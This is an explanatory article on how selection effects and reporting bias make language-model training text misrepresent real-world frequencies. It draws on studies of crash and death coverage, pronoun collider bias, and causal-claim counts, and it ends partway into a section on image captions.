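# Selection effects and reporting bias in the world a text predictor learns

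## From events to text to a predictor

Selection effects and reporting bias are two reasons the world a language model learns from text differs from the real world. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers train it on trillions of words that people wrote, adjusting it until it predicts those words well. But people write about some things far more often than others, and the organisations that collect text keep only part of what they find. A model can therefore predict text very well and still give poor estimates of how often things happen, or for whom they are true.

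Selection bias is a difference between a sample and its population that arises because some cases were more likely than others to get into the sample, as when a telephone survey at midday on weekdays reaches too many retired people. Reporting bias is the form of it that writers introduce when they leave out the obvious and mention the surprising or the valued too often. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used the term for the gap between reality and its description in text. They warned researchers who mined the web for common-sense knowledge against treating how often something is mentioned as how often it happens. They retell a story about Cyc, a large hand-built database of general knowledge, in which its software once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because every person from that time in the database was famous.

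### How a model learns from text

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given any sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each successive token in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, so a next-word predictor is also a probability distribution over texts. Its conditional for a given prompt is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible continuations of that prompt.

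Developers first train a model on the pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that usually comes mostly from the web. This pretraining produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. They then train the base model further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, which produces a post-trained model, such as a chatbot. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, compared with 20.7 trillion for a more recent model described in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026). They then added two much shorter stages on more specialised text. Finally, they post-trained the models on examples of good responses, then on pairs of better and worse ones, and then with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

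The score that pretraining minimises is cross-entropy. For each position in the corpus, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, takes the negative logarithm, and averages over all positions. If p stands for the frequencies in the text and q for the model's probabilities, the cross-entropy is

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x).

Suppose that 70 per cent of the sentences in a corpus that begin "The coin landed on" continue with "heads" and 30 per cent with "tails". A model that gives heads a probability of 0.5 has an average log loss of 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.76. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives heads a probability of exactly 0.7, regardless of how the coins really landed.

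Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, explains why developers settled on this measure. A language model is meant to approximate the true distribution of text, but nobody knows that distribution, so a very large sample of text stands in for it. As a result, he points out, nothing in the training objective separates what a word means from facts about present society. Working in health care is part of the meaning of "nurse", while the word's frequent appearance near "she" is a fact about present society, but both reach the model as patterns of words that occur together.

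Real models get close to this optimum in at least one respect, calibration. A model is calibrated if about 70 per cent of the answers to which it gives 70 per cent probability are right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that pretraining should produce calibration as a by-product. If a model gave 70 per cent probability to answers that were right only 60 per cent of the time, shifting some probability away from those answers would lower its cross-entropy, and long training should already have made such an easy improvement. They tested models of many sizes on four sets of questions with known answers. Base models that answered directly were reliably well calibrated, but models that had gone through post-training, or that reasoned step by step before answering, often were not.

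However, calibration is a weaker property than matching the text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note that a model that gives every string the same probability counts as calibrated in their formal setting. They also prove that a well-trained base model will make errors even when its corpus contains none. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

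Two gaps separate the model from the world. The first is between the model and the text distribution, which is how often writers in the corpus say a thing. The second is between the text distribution and the event distribution, which is how often the thing happens or is true in the world. Larger models and more data of the same kind narrow the first gap but not the second.

### A safe car journey on its way to the corpus

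Suppose a woman drives eleven miles to work and arrives safely. Her journey can affect a model only if someone notices it, and she may barely notice it herself. Two drivers, the police and an insurer would notice a crash on the same road. But crashes are rare. Gordon and Van Durme used American figures for 2006 to estimate that there was one for every 387,562 miles people travelled by car, or roughly 35,000 uneventful eleven-mile trips for each crash.

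Next, someone must write the event down. Gordon and Van Durme trace what people choose to report to two habits of communication. Speakers say only as much as the listener needs, an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice, and they prefer to say what will interest people. The more expected something is, the less likely people are to make it the point of a sentence. They are more likely to mention important things, so reports of a forest fire list the homes it destroyed but seldom the chipmunks. An unusual but trivial event, such as a scratch on the left arm, is rarely recorded. In the text Gordon and Van Durme examined, references to a "plane that crashed" far outnumbered those to a "plane that landed".

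Safe journeys leave some trace in text because writers mention them in passing, as in "I drove to work and found the office locked". Wording can also show indirectly what a writer thinks is normal, as "but" does in "she crashed her car but wasn't hurt". Such evidence is weaker than a plain report and harder to count, but a model trained on enough text can learn from it.

The third stage is publication. If the driver mentions her trip at all, she will probably do so in a message to a colleague or a mileage log, and neither goes on the open web. The crash may produce a news story, a thread on a local forum and a page on a lawyer's site.

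Then a crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, has to fetch the page. The most widely used public source is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed its director and its main engineer about how it chooses pages. The crawler ranks each web domain by how few links separate it from other domains, visits the high-ranking ones first and takes more pages from them. A personal blog that nobody links to is therefore unlikely to be fetched. Facebook and the *New York Times* block the crawler. Its machines are in the United States, so multilingual sites tend to serve them the English version. The staff reject the common description of their archive as a copy of the internet.

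Reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to block AI crawlers. Site owners state their wishes in a file named robots.txt, which crawlers obey voluntarily. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on several thousand news sites that an independent rating group had classed as reputable or as sources of misinformation. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0 per cent of the reputable ones shut out at least one AI crawler entirely, up from 23 per cent in September 2023, against 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. These figures measure what sites permit, not what any corpus contains. A new rule in robots.txt does not remove copies that a crawler took earlier, and Common Crawl cites a 2025 paper which found that a model loses almost none of its general knowledge when its developers obey such rules.

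In the last stage, developers filter and reweight the text. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, and pages without English text, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates reduced the number to 9.7 billion, about one document in 26. Much of the loss was repetition, so much more than one twenty-sixth of the content survived. Removing duplicates can also reduce reporting bias. When two hundred sites reprint the same agency report of a crash, deleting the copies removes some of the excess weight given to crashes. The Olmo developers later raised the share of pages on science and software because that mixture improved test scores. They also used a quality filter, a classifier that scores pages by their similarity to chosen examples, to decide which pages to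 drop and which to repeat.

How often an event appears in the corpus therefore depends on how often it happens multiplied by its chance of getting through every stage, a product that the next section works out. Strictly speaking, reporting bias covers only the second stage and the part of the third where people choose what to publish. The rest is selection by software and the people who run it, which can remove even a written account of a safe journey.

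### One coin, three outputs

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that we confuse three tasks when we read a model's token probabilities as its estimate of how likely things are. They separate the tasks with the example of a biased coin, which lands heads more often than tails. Suppose it lands heads 60 per cent of the time, but writers, who like the word "heads", report heads in 75 per cent of the tosses they describe.

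If the task is to estimate the text distribution, the right probability for "heads" is 0.75, because that is how often writers would put it. If the task is to give the single response most likely to match the next toss, the right probability is 1. Always saying heads is correct on 60 per cent of tosses, whereas saying heads at random on 60 per cent of them is correct on only 52 per cent. If the task is to estimate the event probability, the right value is 0.6. A model can't give the same word all three values, so a token's probability is hard to interpret without knowing which task the training and the prompt have set.

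Pretraining sets the first task. Its result agrees with the third only if the corpus reports events faithfully and at the rates at which they occur, which happens only in toy cases. Reinforcement learning pushes towards the second, because it rewards single outputs and the reward is highest when all the probability is on the best one. Developers limit this with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. Wagner and Abend conclude that researchers who find post-trained models overconfident, judging by token probabilities, have often compared two quantities that were never supposed to agree. The loss of calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found after post-training fits this account. Their result for base models fits it less well, because the share of sampled answers with a given meaning was a usable measure of confidence. But that was confidence in answers to quiz and mathematics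 questions, so the result does not show that a model's probabilities would be right for a coin whose heads get into print more often than its tails.

As a remedy, Wagner and Abend propose asking the model directly for the probability that the coin lands heads. The accurate answer is then 0.6, so training that pushes a model towards accurate answers no longer pushes the probability towards 1. This avoids adding up the probabilities of "heads", "it came up heads" and every other wording, or deciding how to count "probably heads". Ordinary post-training can also improve stated probabilities, whereas removing a bias towards "heads" from the token probabilities would require changing the data or the objective.

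Wagner and Abend acknowledge a weakness in their advice to ask a model directly for a probability. The stated probability matches the world only if the model's underlying estimate is unbiased, and the model forms that estimate largely from the same selected text. Asking directly therefore resolves the confusion of tasks but doesn't remove the selection effects. Models' stated probabilities are also often poorly calibrated in practice, although in an experiment that Wagner and Abend cite, they were better than token probabilities.

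### What a prompt conditions on

This matters to anyone who reads a predictor's continuation of a prompt as information about the world. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a system that predicts what a security camera will show. Its user can learn that the picture will contain a diamond in a vault, but not whether the diamond is really there or a thief has put a screen in front of the lens. For a language model, the camera is the whole process that leads from the world to the internet and then, through scraping and filtering, to tokens. Prompting the model cannot recover information that could never have passed through that process.

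A prompt also reaches the predictor as text, so it conditions on facts only so far as its words imply them. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, typing "New York Times" above an article is a weaker condition than the article having appeared at that newspaper's web address. They still expect a capable predictor to need a model of writers' surroundings, because what people write depends on those surroundings, even though the predictor's output is a prediction of text.

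Suppose a researcher prompts a base model with "On Tuesday she set off for work by car" and counts the crashes in a thousand continuations. The count describes documents that contain such a sentence, and people usually have a reason to write one. If the researcher instead asks for the number of miles per crash, the same model might well give a figure close to the official one, because somebody published that statistic and a crawler found it. But that figure may not apply to the target population, the people the user wants to know about. A figure for American drivers in 2006 may be of little use to someone planning a commute in Lagos.

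## What selection does to learned probabilities, in theory

The recording rate of a kind of event is the share of those events that pass every stage from witness to filter. If crashes have a higher recording rate than safe journeys, the text will overrepresent crashes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information, gives the size of the excess.

### The selection formula

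Let x stand for the circumstances that a prompt describes, such as a drive to work, and y for an outcome, such as a crash. P(y | x) is the probability of the outcome in the world, and P(recorded | x, y) is the recording rate for cases with those circumstances and that outcome. Among the cases that reach the corpus, the probability of the outcome is

P(y | x, recorded) = P(recorded | x, y) × P(y | x) / P(recorded | x).

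The denominator is the average recording rate over all outcomes in those circumstances. Text therefore overrepresents outcomes whose recording rate is above this average and underrepresents those whose rate is below it.

Comparing two outcomes, y and y′, removes the denominator, because it is the same for both. Dividing one formula by the other gives the odds form:

P(y | x, recorded) / P(y′ | x, recorded) = [P(y | x) / P(y′ | x)] × [P(recorded | x, y) / P(recorded | x, y′)].

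The odds of an event in text equal its odds in the world times the ratio of the rate at which writers record the event to the rate at which they record its absence. If the coin lands heads on 60 per cent of all tosses but on 75 per cent of the tosses people describe, the odds of heads are 1.5 to 1 in the world and 3 to 1 in text. Writers must therefore be twice as likely to describe a toss that lands heads as one that lands tails.

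The ratio of recording rates can be far larger for rare and dramatic events. The American figures that Gordon and Van Durme used imply roughly 35,000 safe eleven-mile trips for each crash. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all crashes reach the corpus but only one safe trip in 100,000 does. The ratio is then 50,000, the odds of a crash in the text are about 1.4 to 1, and a model that matched the text perfectly would put the probability of a crash at 59 per cent.

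Selection changes the learned odds only through the ratio of the two outcomes' reporting rates. If one crash in a million and one safe trip in a million reached the corpus, it would contain little about driving, but crashes and safe trips would appear in their true proportions. The same ratio moves some probabilities much further than others. A ratio of 2 turns 50 per cent into 67 per cent but 1 per cent into only 2 per cent.

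The formula needs two adjustments for real text. One crash can produce twelve articles, so the average number of mentions per event should replace the recording rate. The formula must also account for novels, jokes and lies, which add descriptions of things that never happened.

### More text and more detailed prompts

A corpus that describes 100 tosses of the coin will typically put the share of heads within about 4 percentage points of 75 per cent. With a million tosses the typical error falls to about 0.04 points, but the estimate still converges on 75, not 60. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, make the same point about developers who grade a model's answers with a second model that favours long ones. Grading more answers makes the estimate more precise but no less biased. They also list ways corpus builders can create selection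 bias. For example, filters against toxic language may remove a disproportionate amount of text in dialect, and a larger crawl put through the same filter will have the same gap.

More detail in the prompt sometimes helps. If the recording rate depends on x alone, it is the same for every outcome, so it cancels and the probability in text equals the probability in the world. Suppose a corpus contains fifty times as many car journeys in London as in Lagos, but within each city a crash and a safe trip are equally likely to be recorded. The crash rate for the whole corpus will be close to London's, but a prompt that names Lagos will get the rate for Lagos.

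Naming the circumstances in a prompt doesn't correct the bias when writers choose what to mention based on the outcome. Gordon and Van Durme give the example of nationality. Readers assume that a Canadian citizen was born in Canada, so writers seldom mention it, but they do write "an Egyptian-born Canadian". People born abroad will therefore be overrepresented among Canadians whose birthplace appears in text. Adding "Canadian" to the prompt doesn't correct this, because the selection takes place among Canadians.

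Selection still leaves some comparisons accurate. If recording depends only on the outcome, the ratio between the recording rates for crashes and safe trips is the same in all weather. So if ice multiplies the odds of a crash by five, it also multiplies the odds in text by five. Medical researchers rely on this in case-control studies, which recruit people according to whether they have a disease. Such a study can measure how strongly a risk factor is associated with the disease, but not how common the disease is. Similarly, a predictor could correctly rank the risks of driving in different weather but get the size of every risk wrong.

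### When the true probability is recoverable

*Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) gives the exact condition under which the true P(y | x) can be recovered from selected data alone. The paper uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and adds a node for entry into the sample. P(y | x) is recoverable if and only if the diagram implies that entry and outcome are independent given x. In that case, the proportion in the sample needs no correction. Otherwise, no method can recover the true probability without further assumptions, however large the sample.

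Their proof for the simplest case builds two worlds that produce identical data. In one, the coin is fair, but heads are three times as likely as tails to be printed. In the other, the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time, and every toss is equally likely to be printed. Heads make up 75 per cent of the printed tosses in both. A method that uses only the printed tosses must give the same probability of heads for both worlds, so it is wrong about at least one of them. The hard part of proving the general theorem was showing that such a pair exists for every diagram that fails the test.

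People often write about something because of how it turned out. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a training programme whose graduates are more willing to report their earnings if they earn more. News, reviews and biographies are selected in much the same way.

Outside data can rescue the estimate. Suppose there is some further variable c, such as age, and that once x and c are fixed, entry no longer depends on the outcome. Then

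P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c, recorded) × P(c | x),

where the sum runs over the values of c. The first factor comes from the selected data and the second from an unselected source such as a census. Imagine a forum on which 80 per cent of members are under 30. Of these, 70 per cent support some policy, against 40 per cent of older members, so support on the forum is 64 per cent. If only a quarter of the population is under 30, the corrected figure is 47.5 per cent. This is right only if supporters and opponents of the same age are equally likely to post, and people with strong views may well post more. Reweighting a training corpus by age would rest on the same assumption.

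The theorem applies to data on a fixed list of variables, whereas a large corpus also contains accident statistics, census tables and remarks about what is normal. A model that has learned the published crash rate already has some outside data, so the impossibility result applies most directly to probabilities that a model picks up from descriptions of single cases. Further assumptions can also help. For example, the economist James Heckman devised a correction for selection that works if relationships are linear and errors follow a normal distribution. But somebody has to justify such assumptions from outside the data, and Bareinboim and colleagues note that the data alone can rarely reveal selection bias.

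### How selection creates relationships

Selection can also make two unrelated things appear related when both affect whether a case gets into the sample. Inclusion in the sample is then a collider, a variable with two causes, so called because two arrows meet at it in a causal diagram.

For example, sex and year of birth are independent in the population, apart from small differences in the sex ratio at birth. Suppose people get biographies at the following invented rates.

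| Year of birth | Men with a biography, per 1,000 | Women with a biography, per 1,000 | Women's share of the population | Women's share of biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1801 | 2 | 0.2 | 50% | 9% |
| 2001 | 2 | 1.5 | 50% | 43% |

Anyone who learned about people only from these biographies would conclude that women had become far more common over two centuries. The odds form gives the same figures, since the odds that a person in the population is a woman are 1 to 1 in both years, and the ratio of recording rates is 0.1 for 1801 and 0.75 for 2001.

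A collider creates this false relationship only when the ratio between the recording rates of men and women changes over time. If biographers had covered ten times as many people born in 2001, 20 men and 2 women per 1,000, women would make up 9 per cent of the biographies for both years. Their share would be far too low but would show no trend.

The same mechanism explains why the Cyc software inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, a story that Gordon and Van Durme credit to Douglas Lenat, the head of the project. People were more likely to be in the database if they were famous or born recently, so among its entries, being born early implied fame. Reweighting could not have corrected this, because obscure people born before 1900 were never recorded and so had no entries to count more heavily.

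### Pronouns, dates and countries

*Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) tested two language models, Google's BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa, for the same pattern. Both are small models that learned to fill in missing words rather than to predict the next one, and both had Wikipedia in their training text. In McMilin's causal diagram, a person's sex and the date or place of their life both affect their access to resources, and access affects whether they get into the text. No arrow connects sex with date or place. Access is therefore a collider, and a corpus that includes only people with enough access to resources indirectly selects on it. McMilin drew the diagram from intuition and general knowledge and did not estimate it from data.

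The test sentences said only that someone existed at a certain age, as in "In 1953, ___ was a teenager." A follow-up, *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022), used 60 of them for each year or country, combining two word orders, five verb forms and six stages of life. The years ran from 1801 to 2001, and the countries were the ten lowest and ten highest in the World Economic Forum's 2021 ranking of gender equality. McMilin left out old age because the numbers of elderly women and men differ in many places. For each sentence, the test separately added up the probabilities of the male and female words among the model's five most likely answers.

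The first paper gives the slopes, calculated from 36 sentences per year or country. They are measured in percentage points per step along the list of years or countries, with countries ordered from lowest rank to highest. To get a rough upper limit on the effect, McMilin also trained smaller BERT models further on about 105,000 Wikipedia biographies.

| Model | Female words, by year | Male words, by year | Female words, by country | Male words, by country |
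|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | +0.24 | −0.02 | +0.38 | −0.59 |
| RoBERTa large | +0.15 | −0.06 | +0.28 | −0.25 |
| BERT base, trained further on biographies | +0.56 | −0.56 | +0.82 | −0.82 |

Female words became more probable for later years and for countries that rank higher on equality. The follow-up compared the base and large versions of both models and found no obvious trend with size. We would expect this from the selection formula, since a larger model matches the text more closely but not the population. However, a comparison of two sizes of two models is only weak evidence for it.

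Another possible explanation is that the models learned a change in grammar rather than a change in who got written about, since older writers used "he" for a person of either sex. If that fully explained the results, male words should have become less probable for later years, but in the two original models they hardly did. This evidence is weak, because both models also gave more probability to gendered pronouns overall for years after 2000, which could hide a decline in generic "he". The results for countries are stronger evidence against the grammatical explanation, because those sentences are all in modern English and differ only in the country named.

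Real differences in what people wrote are harder to rule out. A model may associate an adult in 1801 with soldiers and ministers, who were men. Attitudes in print have also changed. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) describes models further trained on books from a single decade each. When versions of Llama 3 70B were asked about a homemaker, the answer was a woman 50 per cent of the time after training on books from the 1950s and 34 per cent after books from the 1970s. The share of men for a chief executive fell from 60 to 50 per cent and then rose to 62 across the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s. Shifts like these can change a model's pronouns without any change in who gets written about.

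These explanations partly overlap with McMilin's. Women's exclusion from public office was a real difference between the sexes, and it was also a reason few people wrote about women. Either way, the model's answer is wrong about the sex of a randomly chosen person in 1801. But the experiment cannot show how much of the slope comes from selection, because McMilin did not count pronouns in the training text or vary which biographies went into it.

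Comparing RoBERTa with BERT comes closer to varying the training text, because RoBERTa's included web pages that Reddit users had linked to and BERT's did not. When McMilin put the names of Reddit forums into the sentences, ordered by the share of women among their commenters, the female slope was 0.071 for RoBERTa and 0.006 for BERT. The difference is consistent with an effect of exposure to the selected text. But some forum topics interest one sex more than the other, the two models differ in other ways, and McMilin called for more robust tests.

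Results for later models are more mixed. *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (McMilin, 2022, with results added from February 2024) extended the tests up to GPT-4 Turbo Preview, then OpenAI's newest model. Model size had little effect on the slopes across a thousandfold range, while post-training had more. The date mattered mainly when the sentence left the pronoun open. With "he" left blank in "The doctor told the man that he would be at risk without the vaccination", the female share in RoBERTa large changed by 0.1 points between the earliest dates and the latest. When "someone" replaced "the man", it changed by 16.4 points. This agrees with a simulation in the same paper, in which selection distorted the predictions badly only when the input contained no information about the answer.

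The date had a detectable effect on 74 per cent of such open sentences in an instruction-trained version of GPT-3.5, but on only 24 per cent in GPT-4 and 47 per cent in GPT-4 Turbo Preview. McMilin suggests that the newer models' training data may have included these well-known test sentences. On a simplified set of sentences, the effect was still detectable in 75 per cent of cases for GPT-4 Turbo Preview.

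The overall balance between the sexes can reverse. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), researchers had ten more recent models write 7,950 stories each about people in 106 occupations. At least 80 per cent of the stories had female characters in 35 occupations and male characters in only 5. In American labour statistics, the median occupation is 47.3 per cent male. The researchers suspect deliberate correction by developers or some unplanned effect of training. The stories did not vary the date, so they do not test McMilin's slopes, but they show that nobody can infer a current assistant's pronouns from what selection did to its pretraining text.

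### How often text states a causal claim

Selection also affects what models learn about causes. People repeat a causal claim when it is useful, alarming or in dispute, so the number of times it appears need not match the strength of the evidence. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, tested whether models' answers follow these counts. They used OLMo-7B-Instruct and BLOOM-7B1, two models with public training corpora, and searched each corpus for exact statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer". That statement appears 13,652 times in OLMo's corpus, and "lung cancer causes smoking" appears 99 times.

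The researchers asked the models whether X causes Y and whether Y causes X, for 1,900 causal pairs from one knowledge base and 814 from another. They grouped the pairs by how often the corpora stated them. OLMo was more accurate on the more frequent groups, with rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.95 on the two sets, where 1 would mean accuracy rose with every step up in frequency. For BLOOM, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.69. Averaging within groups makes correlations look stronger than they would for single claims. The linear correlations were also much weaker, at 0.50 and 0.38 for OLMo. Frequent claims may also be easier for other reasons, such as being about familiar things.

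To deal with this second problem, Feng and colleagues invented 100 causal relations between made-up words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted each one into ordinary documents 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times and trained OLMo further on those documents. Accuracy rose with the number of insertions, and since the words had no meaning beforehand, repetition alone must have produced the difference. When they kept 1,000 correct statements and added growing numbers of reversed or negated ones, the model became less confident in the correct relation. The design still differs from pretraining, where statements come in many wordings and from many sources.

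Frequency was a fairly good guide to the truth of the everyday claims in this study. Correct statements were on average 12 times as common as incorrect ones in the two corpora. Frequency is more likely to mislead where writers repeat a mistaken claim more often than they correct it, but the study did not test such cases.

A prompt can also reduce the effect of frequency. The researchers took 100 well-supported causal claims from each of the two knowledge bases and had OpenAI's model GPT-4o write scenarios that made each claim less likely to hold. For example, light rain in a well-drained city makes flooding less likely. When they then tested GPT-4o on the claims from one of the knowledge bases, it agreed with 98 per cent of them without a scenario and 60 per cent with one.

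## Counts of what text mentions against what happens

The selection formula shows that the distortion depends on a ratio of recording rates, but not how large that ratio is. Researchers can estimate the ratio where they can count both mentions and events, as with crashes and deaths. Elsewhere they rely on facts known without counting, such as the fact that nearly everyone has a spleen.

### Counts from a trillion words

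Gordon and Van Durme compared what text mentions with what happens, using Google's counts of short word sequences in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million. "Was late" is about 15 times as common as "was on time". Phrases such as "my eyes" or "her eye" are about 390 times as common as the same phrases with "spleen". People write "won the race" more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners.

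Counts of single words are a crude measure, so Gordon and Van Durme added figures from Knext, a program that parses sentences and extracts general claims such as "a person may breathe". In newspapers, novels, blogs and Wikipedia, Knext found breathing 41,215 times and murder 16,890 times, partly because it discards claims about murder that don't mention a victim. The most quoted comparison therefore depends on the counting method, but the others do not. Knext found eyes about 600 times as often as spleens, and 31,168 cases of people being late against 14 of people being on time. When people judged the quality of 480 of Knext's claims, they preferred those it had found at least twice to those it had found once, but further repetitions made little difference.

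Gordon and Van Durme trace the pattern to the two habits already described. People say no more than the listener needs, which Grice called the maxim of quantity, and they say what will interest others. Three of the five hypotheses are that people leave out what is expected, leave out what is trivial and mention what they value. The fourth is that the bias varies by genre, with sports pages, for example, overreporting matches. The fifth is that people almost never state some basic knowledge, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once, because they have it before they learn to speak or pick it up with the language.

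These hypotheses can predict opposite effects, so it is easy to explain a count with one or the other after seeing it. In the web text, "brown hair" appears 594,997 times and "red hair" 382,989 times. The tendency to leave out what is expected explains why this gap is so much smaller than in the population, while people mention brown hair at all because they mention what they value. Testing the hypotheses requires a separate measure of how expected or valued a thing is.

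### Crashes by car, motorcycle and plane

For travel, Gordon and Van Durme compared mentions with official American figures for 2006. They counted phrases such as "car crash" and "car accident", and the equivalents for motorcycles and planes. The last column below divides the number of mentions by the number of crashes.

| Vehicle | Miles travelled (millions) | Crashes | Miles per crash | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
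|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,682,671 | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 12,401 | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 6,619 | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

The 0.4 does not mean that 40 per cent of car crashes reached the web, because web pages from around 2006 describe crashes from earlier years and other countries, along with fictional ones, while the official figures cover one country in one year. But the odds form needs ratios between the results, and if the extra mentions inflate all three by about the same factor, that factor cancels when we divide one by another. On that assumption, a plane crash received about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash, and a motorcycle crash between six and seven times as many.

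The cancellation is only approximate. People write about plane crashes for decades and read about those on other continents, which inflates the figure for planes more than the figure for cars. The plane figure is also based on only 83 events, so a broader definition that included more light aircraft could reduce it several-fold. Such errors could change the 18,000 a great deal, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

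The distortion is large enough to reverse the ranking of risks. Someone who divided mentions of crashes by miles travelled would conclude that planes crash 88 times as often per mile as cars, but in the official figures cars crash about 206 times as often per mile as planes.

### Causes of death in the news

Deaths are easier to compare with text because officials assign a cause to almost every one. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic made an early comparison with newspaper coverage in 1979. According to a passage quoted in Seenthis' *Charting Death*, they found that diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide did, yet newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about disease. Homicide therefore got roughly 3,000 times as many articles per death, and those articles tended to be more than twice as long.

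Later studies found the same pattern. *Misrepresentation of health risks by mass media* (Bomlitz and Brezis, 2008) reports that health risks that killed more people tended to get fewer reports in American media in 2003. SARS and bioterrorism together killed fewer than a dozen people but generated over 100,000 reports, far more than smoking and physical inactivity, which killed nearly a million Americans.

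*Death in the news*, by Isch, describes a study of major American publishers from 1999 to 2020. The study drew on 823,406 articles, according to Gardiner and Allan in *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*. The publishers ran one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. If this bias were constant over time, coverage of a given risk would rise and fall with deaths from it. But Isch found that changes in deaths accounted for only about 2 per cent of the changes in coverage, so the number of articles is a poor guide even to whether a risk is growing.

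Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) extends the comparison to 2023. It covers 15 causes, which account for 76 per cent of American deaths, and three outlets: the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the website of Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 per cent of the deaths and received 7 per cent of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times. The three outlets differed little despite their different politics. A wider set of more than 200 American news sources gave similar results, so adding more newspapers to a corpus would not remove the bias.

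The terrorism figure is much less stable than the homicide figure. An earlier comparison, Ritchie (2019), *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, put the excess at a factor of almost 4,000 for terrorism and 31 for homicide. The divisor in the newer terrorism figure is only 16 American deaths, but the articles counted include coverage of terrorism in foreign conflicts, and 2023 was the year of the Hamas attack on Israel. The homicide search terms, listed in Acisu (2025), *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, include "killing" and "execution", which also appear in reports of war.

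These counts also leave out text that a language model would learn from. Acisu dropped articles that mentioned a cause only once, to avoid passing references, and many of those were obituaries. A language model trains on the obituaries too, and on medical articles and patients' forums, which discuss heart disease far more often than terrorism. The reporting bias for causes of death therefore varies by genre within a corpus, and a prompt that reads like a news story will bring out a different bias from one that reads like a medical textbook.

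### Purple carrots

Ordinary speakers favour the unusual, as news organisations do when they select stories for an audience. In *Remarkable Features*, Bergey (2023) used recordings of 64 American children at home with their parents, made every four months from age 14 to 58 months. She and her colleagues extracted the adjectives that speakers applied to concrete nouns in these recordings and in a British collection of conversations between adults. They then had people online rate 4,779 adjective-noun pairs by answering questions such as "How common is it for a cow to be a brown cow?" on a seven-point scale from "never" to "always".

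Parents mostly mentioned features that raters considered uncommon. These features were rated, on average, 0.85 points below the middle of the scale ("about half the time"), compared with 0.93 points below for adults talking to each other. Parents of younger children mentioned typical features somewhat more often, but even at 14 months the average was 0.68 points below the middle. The children's own descriptions also favoured atypical features. An earlier version of the study, *Children hear more about what is atypical than what is typical* (Bergey, Morris and Yurovsky, 2020), found the same in parents' speech with a smaller set of 1,901 pairs, using hypotheses and an analysis registered in advance.

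The scale may explain part of this result. Cows come in several colours, and perhaps no single colour applies to half of all cows. If so, a speaker who named the colour of every cow would still be mentioning features from the lower half of the scale. The recordings also don't show which objects people saw but didn't describe.

A controlled experiment avoids both problems because the researchers choose what speakers see. In *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, speakers had to identify objects and could say, for example, "the tomato" or "the yellow tomato". Other participants had already rated how typical each object's colour was. Across 42 objects, the correlation between a colour's typicality and how often speakers named it was −0.86. This supports the hypothesis that people leave out what they expect, and the ratings provide an independent measure of that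 expectation.

However, speakers sometimes include information the listener could do without. *Brown Bear, Brown Bear, What Do You See?* reports experiments in which people used more redundant colour words when talking to children than to adults. The researchers had predicted this because children are slower to find a named object. The redundancy helps the listener search, so it fits a broader principle of cooperation better than a strict rule against saying too much.

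A child who hears about purple carrots also sees plenty of orange ones, which corrects any impression that carrots are usually purple. Bergey points out that children lack this correction for things they can't observe, such as rare objects and unfamiliar social groups. A model trained only on text can't observe anything, so it always lacks it.

### What captions leave out

Captions allow a more direct check, since the picture shows what the writer could have mentioned. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied captions used to train vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. They predicted from Grice's maxims that writers would leave out four kinds of information.

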